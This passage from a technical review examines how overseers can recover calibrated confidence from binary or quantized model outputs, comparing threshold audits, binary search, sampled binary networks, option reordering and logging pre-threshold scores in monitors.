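| Mistral, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.001 |

The sampled-answer column treats a single yes or no as a probability of 1 or 0, which usually gives poor results. The threshold method also gets one bit per question, but it was the most accurate single-query method in six of the eight tests. Both exceptions involved Qwen, whose hidden scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, so reading a bit as a probability adds little error.

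The last column comes from a binary search, in which each repeated query about the same statement halves the range of possible log-odds. In these tests, the range started at −15 to 15. The search might narrow a score to between 50 and 72 percent after five queries, and to between 50 and 53 percent after eight.

The same single bits were also enough for recalibration. With about 1,000 questions, temperature scaling fitted from one query per statement improved log loss by over 98 percent as much as fitting from full scores, averaged over models and datasets. The binary search needed five or six queries per statement to do as well. Log loss is harder to estimate when a model makes many very confident mistakes, because a few records dominate the average. Drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1 cut the error for Qwen on BoolQ from about 1.15 to 0.26, which is still large.

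### The threshold has to move

All of this works only if a graded score still exists somewhere and the auditor can move a threshold across it. A fully saturated unit outputs exactly 0 or 1, so every threshold between those values gives the same bit. The Brier estimate would still work, but it would score the raw bit as if it were a probability. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, the audit would correctly return 0.25, but the auditor couldn't tell from it which cases had been close to the threshold.

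An overseer with access to the network could move the threshold inside the unit by adding a constant to its total. This recovers only as much gradation as the total has. If the total is the sum of four on/off inputs with equal weights, it has five possible values, so changing the threshold can distinguish at most five levels. An overseer with the same access could also read the total directly.

Querying each case once, even with a movable threshold, can show how well calibrated the model is overall but not each case's score. That is enough for an auditor checking whether a service's probabilities are trustworthy, or for a developer who will apply the fitted temperature to the hidden scores. A reviewer who needs to rank a queue of alarms has to query each one several times. Several units with spaced thresholds can give the same information as these repeated queries in a single pass.

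### Random units and random weights

Several noisy copies of a unit can together represent degree, and a single unit that fires at random can do the same over repeated passes. Suppose its firing probability is the sigmoid of its total. Totals of 0.41 and 2.2 make it fire 60 and 90 percent of the time, so a single pass will often give the same bit for both. Over 100 passes, the measured firing rates will usually be within about 10 points of the true values, which is enough to separate the two cases. Over 10 passes, the ranges of measured rates can easily overlap. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) uses random bits during training for a similar reason: thresholding the hidden units would discard useful information that samples preserve across many inputs.

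An overseer still needs labeled cases to convert the firing rate into a probability of harm, as with the averaged votes in hard concept models.

In an early example, *Probabilistic Binary Neural Networks*, Peters and Welling (2018) put the randomness in the weights. They trained image classifiers whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, and each weight has a learned probability of being +1. The sum of a unit's weighted inputs is therefore uncertain during training, and the method approximates it with a bell curve. If the curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the unit outputs +1 with a probability of 69 percent. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the probability is 98 percent. After training, they drew each weight from its learned probability to get an ordinary binary network, and repeated the draw to get more networks.

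On CIFAR-10, a conventionally trained binary network was 88.2 percent accurate, and a network with ordinary weights and activations was 92.4 percent accurate. The binary network with the most likely weights reached 88.6 percent. Averaging over 5 sampled networks gave 90.7 percent, and averaging over 16 gave 91.2 percent. Peters and Welling then ranked the images by confidence, using either disagreement among the sampled networks or a single binary network's highest output probability. The images ranked most confident contained fewer errors when they used disagreement, and larger groups of networks did better than smaller ones.

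This is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems. The groups also made fewer mistakes overall, which lowers the number of errors at every confidence level even if the ranking is no better. Peters and Welling didn't measure calibration, and they discouraged uncertainty in the weights during training because they wanted a single good network.

Two years later, *Training Binary Neural Networks using the Bayesian Learning Rule* (Meng, Bachmann and Khan, 2020) introduced BayesBiNN, which allows a more direct comparison with deterministic training. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, a network trained with the straight-through estimator was confident almost everywhere, even far from any data. A network using BayesBiNN's most likely weights was somewhat less overconfident, and averaging 10 sampled networks gave much more reasonable uncertainty away from the data.

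On photographs, averaging made almost no difference to accuracy. In the 100-class task, the average of the sampled networks was 73.65 percent accurate, the single most likely network 73.68 percent, and straight-through training 72.9 percent. One possible reason is that the sampled networks mostly agreed, in which case their average would also add little information about uncertainty. Meng and colleagues didn't report calibration on these images.

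BayesBiNN also binarizes only the weights. Its hidden units use continuous activation functions and can still be partly on, so its good results on the toy problem don't show that graded confidence survives when units are on/off.

*Bayes2IMC* (Katti, Ruah and colleagues, 2024) later used BayesBiNN's training method to design a chip that draws new binary weights from the natural randomness of its memory cells. In simulations on CIFAR-10, the chip was about as accurate as ideal software. The cells' electrical properties drift over time, but with a correction for this drift, accuracy and ECE held up for a simulated 10 million seconds, or about four months.

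Katti and colleagues also use the sampled networks to tell ambiguous inputs from poorly learned ones, as the credal concept models did. Suppose two networks each give a 50 percent chance that an image shows a truck. If one gives 99 percent and the other 1 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but their predictions differ. The researchers measure this disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction, which gives 0 bits in the first case and 0.92 in the second. In their examples, disagreement was greater for images from classes absent from the training data.

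Random passes can also be used to estimate uncertainty in networks with continuous units. In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) let each unit switch at random between its usual activation function and another one, and measured uncertainty by how much five passes disagreed. They argue that dropout erases some of a network's features on every pass, while switching functions keeps them all available. When they increased the randomness in an image-labeling test, the uncertainty from dropout spread over much of the image, while the uncertainty from switching stayed concentrated near boundaries and errors. This result supports averaging over passes, but because the units are continuous, it doesn't test whether confidence can be recovered from binary outputs.

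### Agreement across reordered options

With multiple-choice questions, an overseer can vary the prompt without changing the network. Khan and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen model what would be most useful during a power failure. At 4 bits, it chose whatever was listed as option A in all four orders of the options. But when they averaged each option's probability across the orders, the correct answer (flashlights and batteries) came first with 38 percent, and the runner-up had 24 percent. Averaging canceled out the preference for the letter A and left the model's weak evidence about the options themselves.

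Over all 1,200 questions, the results were as follows, where "agreement" is the share of the four orders that gave the same answer as the average:

| Model | Bits | ECE, one order | ECE, average of four | AUROC, one order | AUROC, average of four | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16 | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.687 | 0.721 | 0.705 |
| 0.6B | 4 | 0.332 | 0.087 | 0.560 | 0.658 | 0.650 |
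| 0.6B | 3 | 0.514 | 0.054 | 0.499 | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| 1.7B | 16 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.777 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 0.284 | 0.086 | 0.750 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| 1.7B | 3 | 0.351 | 0.060 | 0.495 | 0.538 | 0.540 |

Averaging improved both calibration and ranking at 4 bits, especially for the smaller model. The last two columns are the most relevant to on/off outputs. Counting how many of the four orders agreed ranked the answers almost as well as averaging their probabilities, so four definite answers contained nearly all the usable ranking information in four graded ones. But agreement has only a few possible values, so many answers tie, and an overseer can't set a threshold that separates tied answers.

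The gain over a single order is harder to interpret because the four-order answers are more accurate, so the AUROCs are computed over slightly different sets of right and wrong answers.

At 3 bits, ECE fell steeply while AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Like recalibration, averaging corrected the misreported confidence but recovered almost none of the erased evidence.

For yes-or-no questions, an overseer can swap the letters that stand for "true" and "false" instead of rotating a list of options. When Plaud and colleagues did this, the probability of the same answer changed by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral and 4 for Gemma. They assigned the letters at random to keep this effect from biasing their audit. Averaging over both assignments might improve the confidence estimates for individual answers, but they didn't test that.

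### What recovery costs

Khan and colleagues measure the resources a pass uses by how much weight data the model has to read. Four passes at 4 bits read 1.06 times as much as one pass at 16 bits. For the larger model, the four 4-bit passes ranked answers about as well as the single 16-bit pass (0.782 against 0.777) and had a much lower ECE (0.086 against 0.240). For the smaller model, ECE was also lower, but ranking was worse (0.658 against 0.687). If the hardware can process all four orders together, it reads the weights only once, so averaging requires reading much less data.

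The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Model runs per case | What has to be stored | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold audit | 1 | A threshold, a bit and a label for each case | Calibration of the whole model |
| Binary search | About 5 | Nothing beyond the results | An approximate score for each case |
| Sampled binary networks | 5 to 16 | A probability for every weight, or every sampled network | Average confidence and disagreement |
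| Reordered options | 4 | Nothing beyond the answers | Average confidence and agreement |
| Logging the value before the threshold | 1 | A graded number for each reading | Everything the threshold removed |

Storing several sampled networks can cancel out the memory saved by using binary weights. A binary network needs one bit per weight, so 16 sampled networks take as much memory as one network with 16-bit weights. Drawing fresh samples when needed avoids storing the copies, but the system must then store a graded probability for every weight.

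When the overseer controls the monitor, logging the graded score takes far fewer resources than the other methods. Storing a 16-bit score for each of 100,000 conversations takes 200 kilobytes, compared with 12.5 kilobytes for a single bit each. The other methods are mainly useful when the overseer can't access the graded score or doesn't trust it.

### Keeping a bit and a graded value

The simplest such design shows people the binary output and also stores the value from before the threshold. Researchers have tested versions of this in monitors, including the Gemini probes and GAVEL's optional soft score, but they did not measure how well calibrated the stored values were.

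For sparse dictionaries, logging takes more space because many features are active on each token. In a dictionary of 100,000 features, identifying an active feature takes 17 bits, so recording its strength with another 16 bits nearly doubles the log. The log would also omit features that narrowly missed being active, unless it included their totals too.

A binary sparse coder already computes a total for every feature and uses it to choose which features turn on. But the decoder then ignores the total's size, so a larger total may not be better evidence that the labeled concept is present. Quirke and colleagues didn't test whether it is. The logged totals might also contain leaked information, as in hard concept models.

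In the gated sparse autoencoder, one of the designs reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one part of the encoder determines whether a feature fires, another computes its strength, and the decoder receives the product. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often use a training penalty that shrinks a feature's strength even when this doesn't change which features fire. The gated design was designed to address this shrinkage, and applies the penalty only to the firing decision. An overseer could use the gate as a label and the strength for ranking, but strengths that are better for reconstruction aren't necessarily better measures of confidence.

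Quirke and colleagues propose mixing binary and continuous features in one dictionary, since some concepts are naturally yes-or-no and others vary by degree. Developers could fix the proportion of each kind before training or learn it from the data during training. Quirke and colleagues hope this would reduce reconstruction error and the number of very frequent features, but they leave the design for future work. If training optimized the mixture only for reconstruction, it might binarize a feature that matters for confidence because doing so adds little error. An overseer would want to reserve the continuous slots first for features like the frequent pair that tracks the entropy of Gemma's output.
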